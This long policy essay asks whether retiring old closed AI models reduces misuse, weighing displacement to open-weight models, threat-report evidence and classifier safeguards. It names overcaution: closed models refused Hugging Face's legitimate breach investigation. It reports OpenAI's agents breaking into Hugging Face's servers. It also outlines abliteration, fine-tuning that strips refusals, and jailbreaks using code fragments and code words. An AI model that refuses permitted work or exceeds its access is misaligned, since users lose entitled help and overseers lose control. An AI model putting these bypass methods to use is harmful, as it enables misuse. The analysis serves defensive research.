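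Those scores describe the models as their developers released them. Someone who wants to misuse a model can use a copy with the refusals removed. In one method, called abliteration, someone who has the weights finds the pattern that safety training left there to mark requests as harmful, and cancels it. Meta's small open model Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 on Tech Against Terrorism's test before abliteration and about 3 afterwards. All 13 abliterated models in the October test failed.

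Further training can remove refusals too. *Guardrails Under Test* cites a case in which less than $200 of training on one graphics card cut a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to about 1%. Most misusers wouldn't need to do this themselves, because stripped versions of popular models appear online within three days of release, according to CBS News. It also reports that in late September Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, held more than 29,000 collections of files advertised as uncensored or without safeguards. *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026), by researchers from FAR.AI and the University of Waterloo, describes tests that defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 open-weight models tried.

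Altering a model to remove its safeguards can damage it, especially if it is large, so the altered copy may be less useful than the original's benchmark scores suggest. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI deliberately trained a version to be as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that this version still did worse than o3. At that point, withdrawing o3 would have denied misusers capabilities they couldn't get from gpt-oss. But other open models have improved a great deal since then, and o3 is only now due for retirement.

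### What displacement does to the sum

In the invented example of expected harm, the old model gave 120 units: 1,000 attempts, a 60% chance of getting past the safeguards and an uplift of 0.2. Suppose the developer withdraws it. The people behind 800 of those attempts move to an open-weight model that complies 95% of the time and gives an uplift of 0.15, and the rest give up. The harm is now

800 × 0.95 × 0.15 = 114

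so the withdrawal has prevented only 6 units, or 5%. If the open-weight model is much less capable and gives an uplift of only 0.02, the harm falls to about 15 units, and the withdrawal has prevented nearly nine-tenths of it.

The table shows the harm that remains for other shares of misusers, rounded to whole units.

| Share who switch | Substitute's uplift is 0.15 | Substitute's uplift is 0.02 |
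|---|---|---|
| 100% | 143 | 19 |
| 80% | 114 | 15 |
| 50% | 71 | 10 |
| 20% | 29 | 4 |

In the top row, withdrawing the model raises harm above the original 120 units if more than about 84% of misusers switch to the open-weight model, because that model gives only slightly less help and almost never refuses.

That outcome isn't very likely, though. If the open-weight model is already more useful to misusers than the old closed one, well-informed misusers will have switched to it before the developer retires the old model. The people still misusing the old model are mostly those who don't know about the alternative, can't run it or don't want to make the effort, and many of them may not switch after the retirement.

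The right-hand column is probably too optimistic for a different reason. A misuser whose open-weight option is poor may try the developer's newest model. In the earlier example, that model complied with 5% of attempts and gave an uplift of 0.9 when it did, which is better for him than an open model with an uplift of 0.02. If all 800 attempts went to the newest model, the harm would be 36 units instead of 15.

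Which column is more realistic depends on the kind of harm. Even a small free model can write abusive or fraudulent messages. Open-weight models are more likely to fall short on difficult hacking or laboratory work, but older closed models are also less useful for those tasks. Retiring an old closed model prevents the most harm when it can do something harmful that no open model can do yet. According to Epoch's figures, open models usually catch up within a few months.

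These calculations cover only misusers who can switch to an open-weight model. They don't apply to prompt injection against a business or to users who become dependent on a chatbot.

### Money, skill and effort

Supporters of retirement can reply that running an open-weight model is harder than downloading it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is too large for a home computer. But *Guardrails Under Test* calls this "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because anyone with enough hardware can run the model and sell access to it.

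Such services already exist for ordinary open-weight models, and they are cheap. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone misusing an old Claude model would save money by switching to either open-weight model.

Someone who uses an open-weight model through a hosting company gives up some privacy. The company knows which model its customers use, can close their accounts, and may add its own filters. In an audit of Kimi K3, Anzen Research found that some of the refusals it recorded came from the provider rather than the model. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers of open models could work with hosts on monitoring. But a host that didn't care about misuse, perhaps in a country with few rules, could offer a leading model with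 its safeguards removed to anyone with an account.

Small open-weight models can run on the user's own computer, without a hosting company. Tech Against Terrorism ran a version of an Alibaba model with its safeguards removed on a laptop, and it responded to requests about a biological toxin and explosives. But a model that fits on a laptop is usually far less capable than Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5. To use a strong model, a misuser must either rely on someone else's computers or have expensive hardware and the skill to run it privately.

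These obstacles probably matter most to casual misusers. Someone who wants to frighten an ex-partner may try an app already on his phone and give up when it refuses. A gang that lives off fraud will spend an afternoon setting up an open-weight model. The misusers who switch could therefore be a small share of the total but account for a large share of the harm.

When people who misuse a model switch to one they run themselves, the developer also can no longer monitor them. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that the company could discover this partly because its models run on its own systems. If the developer had been monitoring an old model properly, withdrawing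 it could leave the amount of misuse almost unchanged and make it harder to detect.

Retirement may also push honest customers towards open-weight models. Verint's main choice to replace Claude Haiku 3 is the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. That may be a good choice for Verint, but open models tend to be more vulnerable to prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker from the security company Gray Swan, in which attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. A business that moved to a model like Nemotron would be more exposed than before, unless it added its own protections.

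### What an average lag can hide

Open models could be four months behind on average but a year behind in a particular field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning with flat-pack furniture. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 vary even more. The model scored 91.4% on the GPQA science questions, level with Opus 4.8, but 41.7% to Opus 4.8's 60.7% on a private test of rewriting programs in another language.

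The largest gaps are in advanced hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test with 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The best closed models achieved the most serious outcome, running any code they chose on the target, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5.

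That comparison used the newest and strongest closed models, not the ones facing retirement, so it is a weaker objection to the displacement argument than it looks. An open model can be far behind the leading closed models and still be a good replacement for a legacy one. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which had already matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks.

This could change as today's leading models age. AISI measured some of the largest jumps it has seen in models' hacking ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warns that the lag it has measured for open models doesn't predict whether they will repeat those jumps. If open models took two years to match GPT-5.5, it would become a legacy model before it had an open equivalent. Withdrawing it then could prevent far more harm than withdrawing Sonnet 4 did. A developer would have to repeat the comparison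 with open models for each model and each kind of harm.

This matters most in biology, where the evidence is thinnest. AISI cautions against applying its hacking results to other areas, and neither GPQA nor the BioTIER refusal test measures how much a model helps someone doing laboratory work. An open-weight model could match an old closed one on exam questions and still be worse at finding the mistake in a failed experiment.

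### A developer's responsibility for its own product

Some people will think this calculation is irrelevant because OpenAI and Anthropic are responsible for what their own models do, and someone else is responsible for a Qwen model whose safeguards have been removed. Similarly, a shopkeeper who sells a knife to a customer who has just threatened his neighbour can't excuse himself by saying that the shop next door sells knives too.

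Kapoor and colleagues observe that developers and users usually treat closed models "with product safety expectations", while it is less clear who is responsible for the safety of an open one. They don't argue that closed models should be withdrawn. But the expectation fits closed models, because the company runs the model, charges for each request and can switch it off. Alibaba can do none of this for a copy of Qwen3-235B on someone else's server.

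This matters even to someone who cares only about results, because if every company defends its weakest model by pointing to another company's, no company has to improve. Marshall and colleagues want developers to adopt a common minimum standard for refusals for much the same reason, since a strict policy at one company gives incomplete protection while others stay permissive. Tech Against Terrorism wants hosting companies to keep models stripped of their safeguards out of search results and to check the identity of people who use them. If hosting companies did this, stripped models would be harder to find, and old closed models could become the easy option again.

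Restrictions on open-weight models may not come soon. Hugging Face calls some of Tech Against Terrorism's recommendations incompatible with open research, and in July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Hugging Face's own experience also shows why people want permissive models. When OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, the leading closed models refused to help investigate because they misclassified the work as an attack, so Hugging Face used Chinese open-weight models instead.

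But responsibility doesn't settle what a developer should do about an old model. The shopkeeper can refuse the customer who made the threat and keep selling knives to everyone else. A developer that can recognise and block harmful requests to an old model has met much the same duty without withdrawing the model. If it can't do that reliably, or won't pay for it, the argument for withdrawal is stronger, even if most of the people who lose access soon find another model.

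## What happens to misuse when a model is withdrawn

To find out how many misusers give up when a model is withdrawn, researchers would have to count misuse attempts before and after the shutdown, across every tool those people might turn to. Counting attempts on the withdrawn model alone would not be enough, because they fall to zero whether misusers stop or switch to another tool.

### What a before-and-after count would need

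The numbers in this table are invented. They show monthly attempts at misuse around the shutdown of one model.

| Where people try | Month before | Month after |
|---|---|---|
| The retired model | 1,000 | 0 |
| The developer's other models | 2,000 | 2,300 |
| Other companies' closed models | 5,000 | 5,300 |
| Open-weight models on hosting services | 4,000 | 4,200 |
| Total | 12,000 | 11,800 |

The developer sees only its own models, where attempts fall from 3,000 to 2,300. On those figures the shutdown looks like a clear success, but the total falls by only 200. The result also depends on what would have happened anyway. If attempts had been growing by 2% a month, the total would have reached 12,240 without the shutdown, so the shutdown prevented 440. (Nobody can count attempts on models that people run on their own computers, and a misuser who moves may get better or worse help than before.)

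Anthropic retired eight models on six dates in 2026, and its deprecation page gives no misuse figures for any of them. OpenAI's June threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), doesn't discuss retirements. Someone may have published misuse figures elsewhere, but a complete count would need records from several competing companies.

Anthropic could at least compare misuse across its own models. Its developer console lets customers download their usage by model and by API key, so the company evidently records which model each key calls. It could take the accounts it flagged for misusing Opus 4.1 in July 2026 and check what they did after it withdrew the model on 5 August.

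The timing of the shutdowns would make even that comparison hard to interpret. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones, and each of its shutdowns from February 2026 onwards came within about three weeks of a release. For example, Haiku 3 stopped working four days after Opus 4.7 came out, and Opus 4.1 twelve days after Opus 5. Some of these gaps assume that Anthropic sets a model's earliest retirement date one year after its release, as it did for Fable 5. If misuse of the remaining models rose after a shutdown, the extra attempts could come from displaced misusers or from people trying out the new model. June would be even harder to interpret, because Anthropic shut down Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 on the 15th, three days after it had switched off Fable 5 for everyone.

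Some misusers will leave a model before it is withdrawn if they see a retirement notice, so the "before" period in a before-and-after comparison has to end before the announcement. Nobody had time to prepare for Fable 5's suspension, but the model had been on sale for only three days, which is too short to establish a normal level of misuse.

### Which models misusers choose

Without such a count, the next best evidence comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe accounts they have banned. These reports are relevant to the premise that misusers pick whichever model is easiest to misuse.

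OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a growing number of malicious users who appeared to use several models. One operation, probably Russian, had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video generator. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that a group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to improve automated phishing that they wanted to run on DeepSeek. The February 2026 edition of OpenAI's report adds that people may use different models for different steps of an operation.

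These people seem to choose tools by what each does well, rather than by which has the weakest safeguards. But this still makes it easier for misuse to move to other models, because an operation that already uses several companies' models loses little when one company retires one of them.

The operations in OpenAI's June 2026 report don't fit either the case for retirement or the usual reply to it. Two groups of accounts, both probably in China, used ChatGPT to write political comments and make cartoons aimed mainly at Americans. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China, so the operators connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. They could have used capable Chinese open-weight models for free. ChatGPT refused some of their requests, including requests for personal attacks on a Chinese dissident, but they kept using it for other work. OpenAI couldn't determine why they preferred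 American models.

The misusers may have thought ChatGPT wrote better English. Most of what they wanted was also hard to distinguish from ordinary political speech, so its safeguards may rarely have blocked them. Either way, they didn't take the easiest option available, and they hadn't switched to an open-weight substitute. The report doesn't give the model version, so outsiders can't tell whether the misusers were using an old model or a current one.

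Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This misuse involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models, which have its strongest protections, apart from one case of illicit distillation (using a model's answers to train another model).

That is weak evidence that misusers avoid well-guarded models. Fable 5 was open to the public for only about nine weeks of that nine-month period, and Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners. The cases are also the most notable ones, and Anthropic says they are not typical misuse. "Opus" could mean Opus 3, which was retired in January, or Opus 5, which came out in July, so the class names don't show whether anyone preferred an older model.

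Some cases suggest that serious hackers care more about what a model can do than how readily it complies. In one, criminals collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A model from 2024 would probably have struggled to do this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) had already concluded that misusers were adapting their operations to exploit AI's most advanced capabilities. If that holds generally, older models matter less for the worst cyberattacks than for simpler crimes.

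Other misusers may have little choice of model. One attacker in the 2026 report used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack further organisations. A thief can call only the models the key gives access to, so withdrawing one would hinder the thief if the others were harder to misuse. A better-organised group would probably recover quickly. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it, and a group able to do that would presumably find another model.

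In a separate analysis, Anthropic classified the techniques of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. During those months, it retired Sonnet 3.5, Opus 3, Sonnet 3.7 and several other models. If it added which model each account used and when, readers could see whether misuse concentrated on models about to be retired and where it appeared afterwards. The 832 include only banned accounts with enough detail to analyse, so they might not represent the rest.

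### What one company can't see

A company's investigators see only the accounts on its own service. If OpenAI bans a fraudster who then opens an account with Anthropic, OpenAI's staff see the misuse stop and Anthropic's staff see a new case. Neither can tell that the fraudster has moved unless they share information. In its June 2025 threat report, OpenAI called itself "only one part of the world of AI" and directed readers to Google's and Anthropic's reports for a fuller account.

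AI companies can sometimes match their misuse cases to each other's. According to Axios, OpenAI confirmed that a group it had disrupted was the one Anthropic had recently flagged. If companies compared cases routinely around a model's shutdown, they could roughly measure how much misuse moves from one closed model to another.

Researchers can also monitor the underground forums where criminals talk to each other. Rediff's *Why AI Hasn't Revolutionised Cybercrime Yet* (2026) describes how researchers at the universities of Edinburgh, Cambridge and Strathclyde analysed more than 100 million posts from such forums. They found that cybercriminals were experimenting widely with AI but struggling to gain much from it. Coding assistants helped skilled users more than beginners, and the safeguards in major chatbots limited some harmful uses.

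That last finding means that some people run into safeguards and don't get the same help elsewhere. Researchers could use the same method to test a retirement directly, by searching forum posts from the weeks around a shutdown for people asking what to use instead and checking whether they found it. Forum members may exaggerate, but their posts can cover more than one company's service.

### Boko Haram's several chatbots

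The most detailed account of how a violent group chooses between AI tools is Antonia Juelich's July 2026 University of Cambridge study of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in Nigeria. It draws on 57 interviews with 27 former members. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members named six chatbots, including Meta AI.

Both main factions had set up specialist AI units, which managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several services. Lower-ranking fighters generally passed their questions up to these units. Foreign trainers linked to Islamic State brought laptops and taught selected commanders how to write prompts and jailbreak the models. When a model refused a request, trained users tried to get around the refusal or asked the trainers for help. When a company blocked an account, they moved to another.

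Losing a model would be a small problem for a unit that works this way, since it already has accounts elsewhere and people whose job is to deal with refusals. Daniel Byman of Georgetown University, quoted in The Indian Express' *How terrorist groups are using AI to gain an edge in battle*, says terrorist groups are "mixing and matching" AI systems to avoid safeguards. Other extremists have fewer resources. DW reports that researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that fights online threats (not the Chinese AI company), saw extremists splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. People who share a subscription may find a withdrawal more inconvenient.

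Almost any model would have answered some of Boko Haram's questions. A former commander described how the group asked AI how to jump motorcycles over the trench around a military base, giving it the type of motorcycle and the distance. The group then modified the motorcycles and practised, sometimes with fatal results, until an attack succeeded. Better safeguards would have little reason to block a question that a stunt rider might also ask, so moving the group to a newer model would have changed nothing.

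Requests about explosives are different, and former members said the models had helped with those too. But the study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities. Google disputed the study's significance, telling the New York Times that its experts had found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse".

Meta objected that the research relied on older models, and most of the methods described date from 2024 or earlier. The press accounts name products but not versions, and a model that is old now may have been the newest one available when Boko Haram used it. The interviews show people getting round the safeguards in place at the time by sharing methods and changing accounts, but they don't show anyone seeking out an older model because its refusals were weaker. Juelich didn't test whether the same tactics would work against the latest safeguards.

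### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

In at least one case, a researcher publicly asked for the withdrawal of an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, because people were misusing it, and its distributor later removed it. This is the open image generator that produced nudity in the experiments on combining models.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION, a collection of online images used to train image generators, contained child sexual abuse material. Stanford identified an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit images. Thiel said that "legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download", particularly versions often used to make abusive images and lacking safeguards to block them (Fortune, 2023). He singled out CivitAI, a site popular with people making AI-generated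 pornography.

The main copy of the model stayed up for another eight months. LAION released a cleaned version of its dataset in August 2024, and Thiel praised the improvement but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". According to The Star's *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* (2024), the New York company Runway ML removed the model from Hugging Face on 29 August.

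Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained", not a response to abuse, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Companies that retire closed language models tend to give similarly routine reasons. In both cases, outsiders can't tell how much misuse influenced the decision.

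The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 took down one download page. In a Hugging Face notice titled *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*, the user muhammad-mujtaba-ai told people to "use other instead of this" without naming an alternative. Anyone who had already downloaded the files could keep using them, adapt them or upload them again. Runway could not count misuse before or after the removal because the model ran on other people's computers.

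Shutting down a closed language model cuts off existing users and newcomers at the same time. Removing a model download only inconveniences newcomers, so someone who has already adapted the model to make abusive images can keep using it. Even newcomers who can't get Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Runway can use identical files from another source. Someone who loses a closed model from every service has to switch to a different model, which may be less useful or refuse more often.

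Retiring a closed model should therefore do more to prevent misuse of that model than Runway's removal of the image generator did. Runway's case is a better precedent for attempts to withdraw open-weight language models.

### The teddy bear that ran on GPT-4o

In November 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, gave OpenAI a reason to cut off FoloToy, a Singapore company that was using an older model. The group's researchers had tested Kumma, FoloToy's AI-powered teddy bear. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, reports that the toy ran on GPT-4o by default, three months after GPT-5 came out. With GPT-4o, it gave tips for "being a good kisser" and, after simple but persistent prompting, explained sexual fetishes in detail. It then asked the user, supposedly a child, which would be the most fun to explore.

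OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules on protecting minors, but other customers could still use GPT-4o through the API. FoloToy stopped selling the toy and announced a safety audit, which took about a week.

The suspension couldn't address every problem PIRG had found. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) mentions advice on finding and lighting matches among the toy's questionable answers. According to Landymore, that advice came from tests in which Kumma ran on a model from the French company Mistral. FoloToy's customers could choose which AI powered the bear, so cutting off GPT-4o would still have left them able to use Mistral's model.

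Accounts of what replaced GPT-4o differ. Later in November, Landymore found that FoloToy's website offered two versions of GPT-5.1, which suggested that OpenAI had restored access, though neither company answered his questions. AFP, citing FoloToy's website, reported that the toy now ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Both accounts could be true if the toy used the models at different times or offered them as options.

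FoloToy probably built its product on GPT-4o and kept it there, as many businesses do, rather than choosing the model to escape better safeguards. With customers like this, a shutdown can reduce harm even if no misuser gives up, because it forces the business to choose a model again. FoloToy seems to have done so within a couple of weeks.

But the developer doesn't control which model the business chooses next. If AFP is right, the bear's conversations moved to another company's system, where OpenAI could neither screen nor monitor them. Whether the toy became safer depends on how the new model talks to children. The easiest way to find out would be to repeat PIRG's conversations with the new model.

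### When a model closes in one place only

Misuse moves most easily when the same model is still sold elsewhere. Anthropic's retirement dates don't apply to Amazon Bedrock or the Google-managed version of Claude, but they apply to the services Anthropic operates on the same two clouds. Amazon and Google customers can therefore reach Claude through two services, where the same model may be retired on different dates.

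Google also tracks retirements separately for two services, the Gemini Developer API and Vertex AI, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*. Retirement dates can differ widely between services. Microsoft closed one GPT-4o snapshot on its standard Azure service more than nine months before OpenAI planned to close its last GPT-4o text snapshots. However, Microsoft will let customers' fine-tuned versions run until about nine months after OpenAI's date.

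A misuser who loses a model on one service and finds it on another is still using a model with the same capability and trained refusals. They need a new account and may face different classifiers and monitoring. Before claiming that a shutdown has reduced misuse, a developer would have to check that the model had been withdrawn everywhere, or at least count misuse on the services that still offered it.

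Researchers could use the gaps between shutdown dates. Suppose Anthropic closes a model in June and Amazon keeps it until September. If misuse of that model on Amazon's service jumps in June, the increase gives a rough count of misusers who wanted that model enough to follow it. A new release would be less likely to distort this comparison than a comparison between different models, especially if it arrived on both services at the same time. To make the count, Amazon and Anthropic would have to share their misuse records and agree before the first shutdown on what to look for.

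## Adding current safeguards to old models

A developer can leave an old model running and screen requests to it with the classifiers it uses for newer models. Businesses and researchers would keep a model they depend on, and misusers would lose much of their reason for choosing it. Nobody knows how many misusers give up when a developer withdraws a model, but a developer that screens requests may not need to find out. For some harms, the published results are good enough to make screening a serious alternative to retirement.

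### How a misuse classifier works

A misuse classifier is usually a language model retrained to score how likely a text is to be harmful instead of answering messages. The system blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built the system it announced in January 2025.

Anthropic's team started with written rules, which the company calls a constitution. The rules list what the classifiers should stop, such as advice on purifying restricted chemicals, and what they should let through, such as school chemistry. A language model with no trained refusals then wrote large numbers of questions and answers of both kinds. The team translated and paraphrased these examples and put them into known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers would recognise a forbidden topic in French or inside a story. They also had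 a model invent new attacks. They then trained the classifiers on all of this and on ordinary harmless text.

The system has two classifiers. One checks the user's message, and the other rescores the answer after every token the model writes, so the system can stop an answer before it is finished. In a test with 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the system stopped the answer too late to prevent harmful information in 1.17% of cases.

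The connection between classifier and model also has to work. During Anthropic's first large test, a fault in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer, which made it seem that someone had beaten the classifiers completely. A developer that connects a good classifier to an old endpoint could make the same kind of mistake, so it would need to test the connection.

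### One classifier for several models

A classifier that reads only text can screen any model that produces text. Sharma and colleagues built their classifiers from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, and used them to guard the larger Sonnet 3.5. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used classifiers built from the same small model to guard Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. They later trained a classifier from Haiku 4.5 and used it to guard Opus 4, which is about five months older than Haiku 4.5. Opponents of retirement propose guarding older models with newer classifiers in this way, although Cunningham and colleagues did it in a test and not for paying customers.

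They also assume that the model behind the classifier makes little difference. When they compare attacks on a system guarding Sonnet 3.7 with attacks on one guarding Opus 4, they argue that a system's robustness depends mostly on its classifier. If they are right, a classifier that works well on a new model should work about as well on an old one. However, they base this argument on the earlier study, not on a test of the same classifier with both models.

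OpenAI has already replaced a classifier while leaving old models in place. In October 2025, OpenAI shut down its "text-moderation" classifiers and recommended a newer one, "omni-moderation". The June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 stayed on sale for another year. A business that screened its GPT-4 traffic could therefore update the screening and leave the model alone. (Classifiers become outdated too, and someone has to keep replacing them for as long as the old model runs.)

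### What the first classifiers achieved

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. Participants were given ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying. No submitted jailbreak got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so Anthropic couldn't have sold it.

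The improved version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted topics. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Sonnet 3.5 from 86% to under 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and required 23.7% more computation. Sharma and colleagues had discarded attacks that failed even on a model with no trained refusals, so the 86% isn't the success rate of a typical jailbreak.

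They also measured how much each layer contributed, which matters for deciding whether an old model needs replacing. The table shows how often a sample of prompts from the human test succeeded.

| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Trained refusals | 14% |
| Trained refusals and input classifier | 2% |
| Trained refusals and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Because the classifiers made a large difference here and trained refusals made little, an old model with new classifiers should be nearly as safe as a new model with the same classifiers, at least for these weapons. But the comparison probably understates the value of safety training, because participants had written the prompts to get past classifiers. They often reworded a question until it looked harmless, which gave the model little reason to refuse. Safety training may also have improved since then.

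A classifier doesn't have to be perfect to spoil a long project. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process in which every step must succeed. They assume that a fully detailed answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step and a half-detailed one gives 50%. An attacker who gets the full answer 60% of the time and the partial one 40% of the time then completes each step with probability

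0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

If an attacker has a 77% chance of completing each step with a guarded model, the chance of completing all ten is 0.77¹⁰, or about 7%. With an unguarded model, it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A real attacker could ask follow-up questions and recover from some failures, so the true gap would be smaller. The risk of failure doesn't compound for someone who wants a single threatening letter, because that takes only one step.

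### Detectors that read the model's internal activity

The first system checked questions and answers separately, and attackers learned to exploit this. Some scattered the pieces of a forbidden question through a block of computer code and told the model to assemble and answer it. Others had the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals, so that a classifier checking only the answer would see something like a recipe.

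Cunningham and colleagues responded with a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. It took 50% more computation to run, so they added a first classifier that uses less computation, screens all traffic and passes on about a tenth of it. Because the first classifier sends suspicious requests to the better one instead of refusing them, it can flag many innocent requests without inconveniencing users. OpenAI's biology safeguards also have two stages, but their first stage looks for the topic of biology, while Anthropic's looks for jailbreak attempts.

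In the latest version, a linear probe does the first screening. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Since the model has to compute the activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe would need about 20,000 times less computation per token than even a small separate classifier.

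The table compares the four versions tested. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

| Version | Model guarded | Cost (first version = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
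| Question and answer read together | Opus 4 | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | Opus 4 | 28 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is clear, but the probe's apparent gain in robustness is uncertain because the last figure comes from a single weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous version's rate, testers would have found about two. They worked for an estimated 1,736 hours without finding an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

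Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% in the earlier study to 0.05%. The drop is only about a third when measured against Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%.

Unlike a text classifier, a probe works on only one model, because a pattern in Sonnet 4.5's activations has no meaning in Opus 3's. To protect an old model with a probe, a developer has to run training examples through that model, record the activations and fit new weights. This isn't especially hard. Cunningham and colleagues did it for Sonnet 4 when the model was at least five months old, using about a quarter of their training examples. Attacks got past the probe only about 1.4% of the time.

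A developer could also give the old model new safety training, but that could change any of its answers, and customers chose a snapshot to avoid such changes. A classifier leaves the answers it doesn't block unchanged. Retraining may also be less effective. When Sharma and colleagues tried to train a model against successful attacks, training it to resist them in one setting, such as ordinary text, didn't reliably make it resist them in another, such as computer code.

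### Which old models have them

Anthropic decides which models get real-time classifiers mainly by how capable they are. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said Sonnet 4 was the most capable of its models that had only the lower of its two levels of protection. Every Claude model it considered more capable, including Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, therefore had the higher level, with classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. These models keep the classifiers as they age.

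Anthropic could have put a weapons detector on Sonnet 4, because Cunningham and colleagues had published results for one in January 2026, a month before the risk report. Anthropic evidently didn't think the model was capable enough to need one. The same reasoning may apply to Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5.

Protection against hacking is less certain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 says that the company's safety policy set no formal threshold for hacking ability at any level of protection. The model had solved nearly all of Cybench, a standard set of hacking challenges, when given 30 tries at each. The higher level of protection therefore doesn't guarantee that a model released at that time has a strong classifier against hacking. Anthropic has since added such protections to its strongest models, but an older model would have them only if the company had added them after its release.

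OpenAI's published API screening starts with GPT-5, so it excludes earlier models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It also excludes GPT-4, o1 and several other models that OpenAI scheduled for shutdown in October 2026. Retiring those models closes part of the gap without extending the screening to them.

A model sold through a cloud company may have different protections. Microsoft, for example, has its own safeguards on Azure, as its lawsuit over stolen keys shows. A probe has to run on the same machines as the model, so if Amazon or Google runs a Claude model on its machines, the probe has to run there too. A text classifier could run elsewhere, but some customers use a cloud service to keep their data inside it.

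Anthropic has added classifiers to models after release at least twice. It brought back Fable 5 in July 2026 with a new classifier. Earlier, throughout December 2025, it ran the probe system on real traffic to Sonnet 4.5, which had come out about two months before. This was a "shadow" deployment, in which the system records what it would have blocked but doesn't block it. Neither model was more than a few months old, so these cases show that the method works technically, but not that a developer will use it on a model it wants customers to leave.

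### Sending a conversation to another model

When a classifier flags a message, the system can also pass it to a different model. OpenAI began doing this in ChatGPT in September 2025. If a conversation with GPT-4o became sensitive, such as when the user seemed to be in acute distress, a reasoning model could answer instead. Anthropic's fallback from Fable 5 works on the same principle, but its purpose is to limit uplift.

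Redirection suits this kind of harm better than blocking. Someone who mentions suicide needs a good answer, and an error message could make things worse. A false alarm also does less harm because the user still gets a reply, so a developer can set the classifier to flag more conversations than if flagged conversations were blocked.

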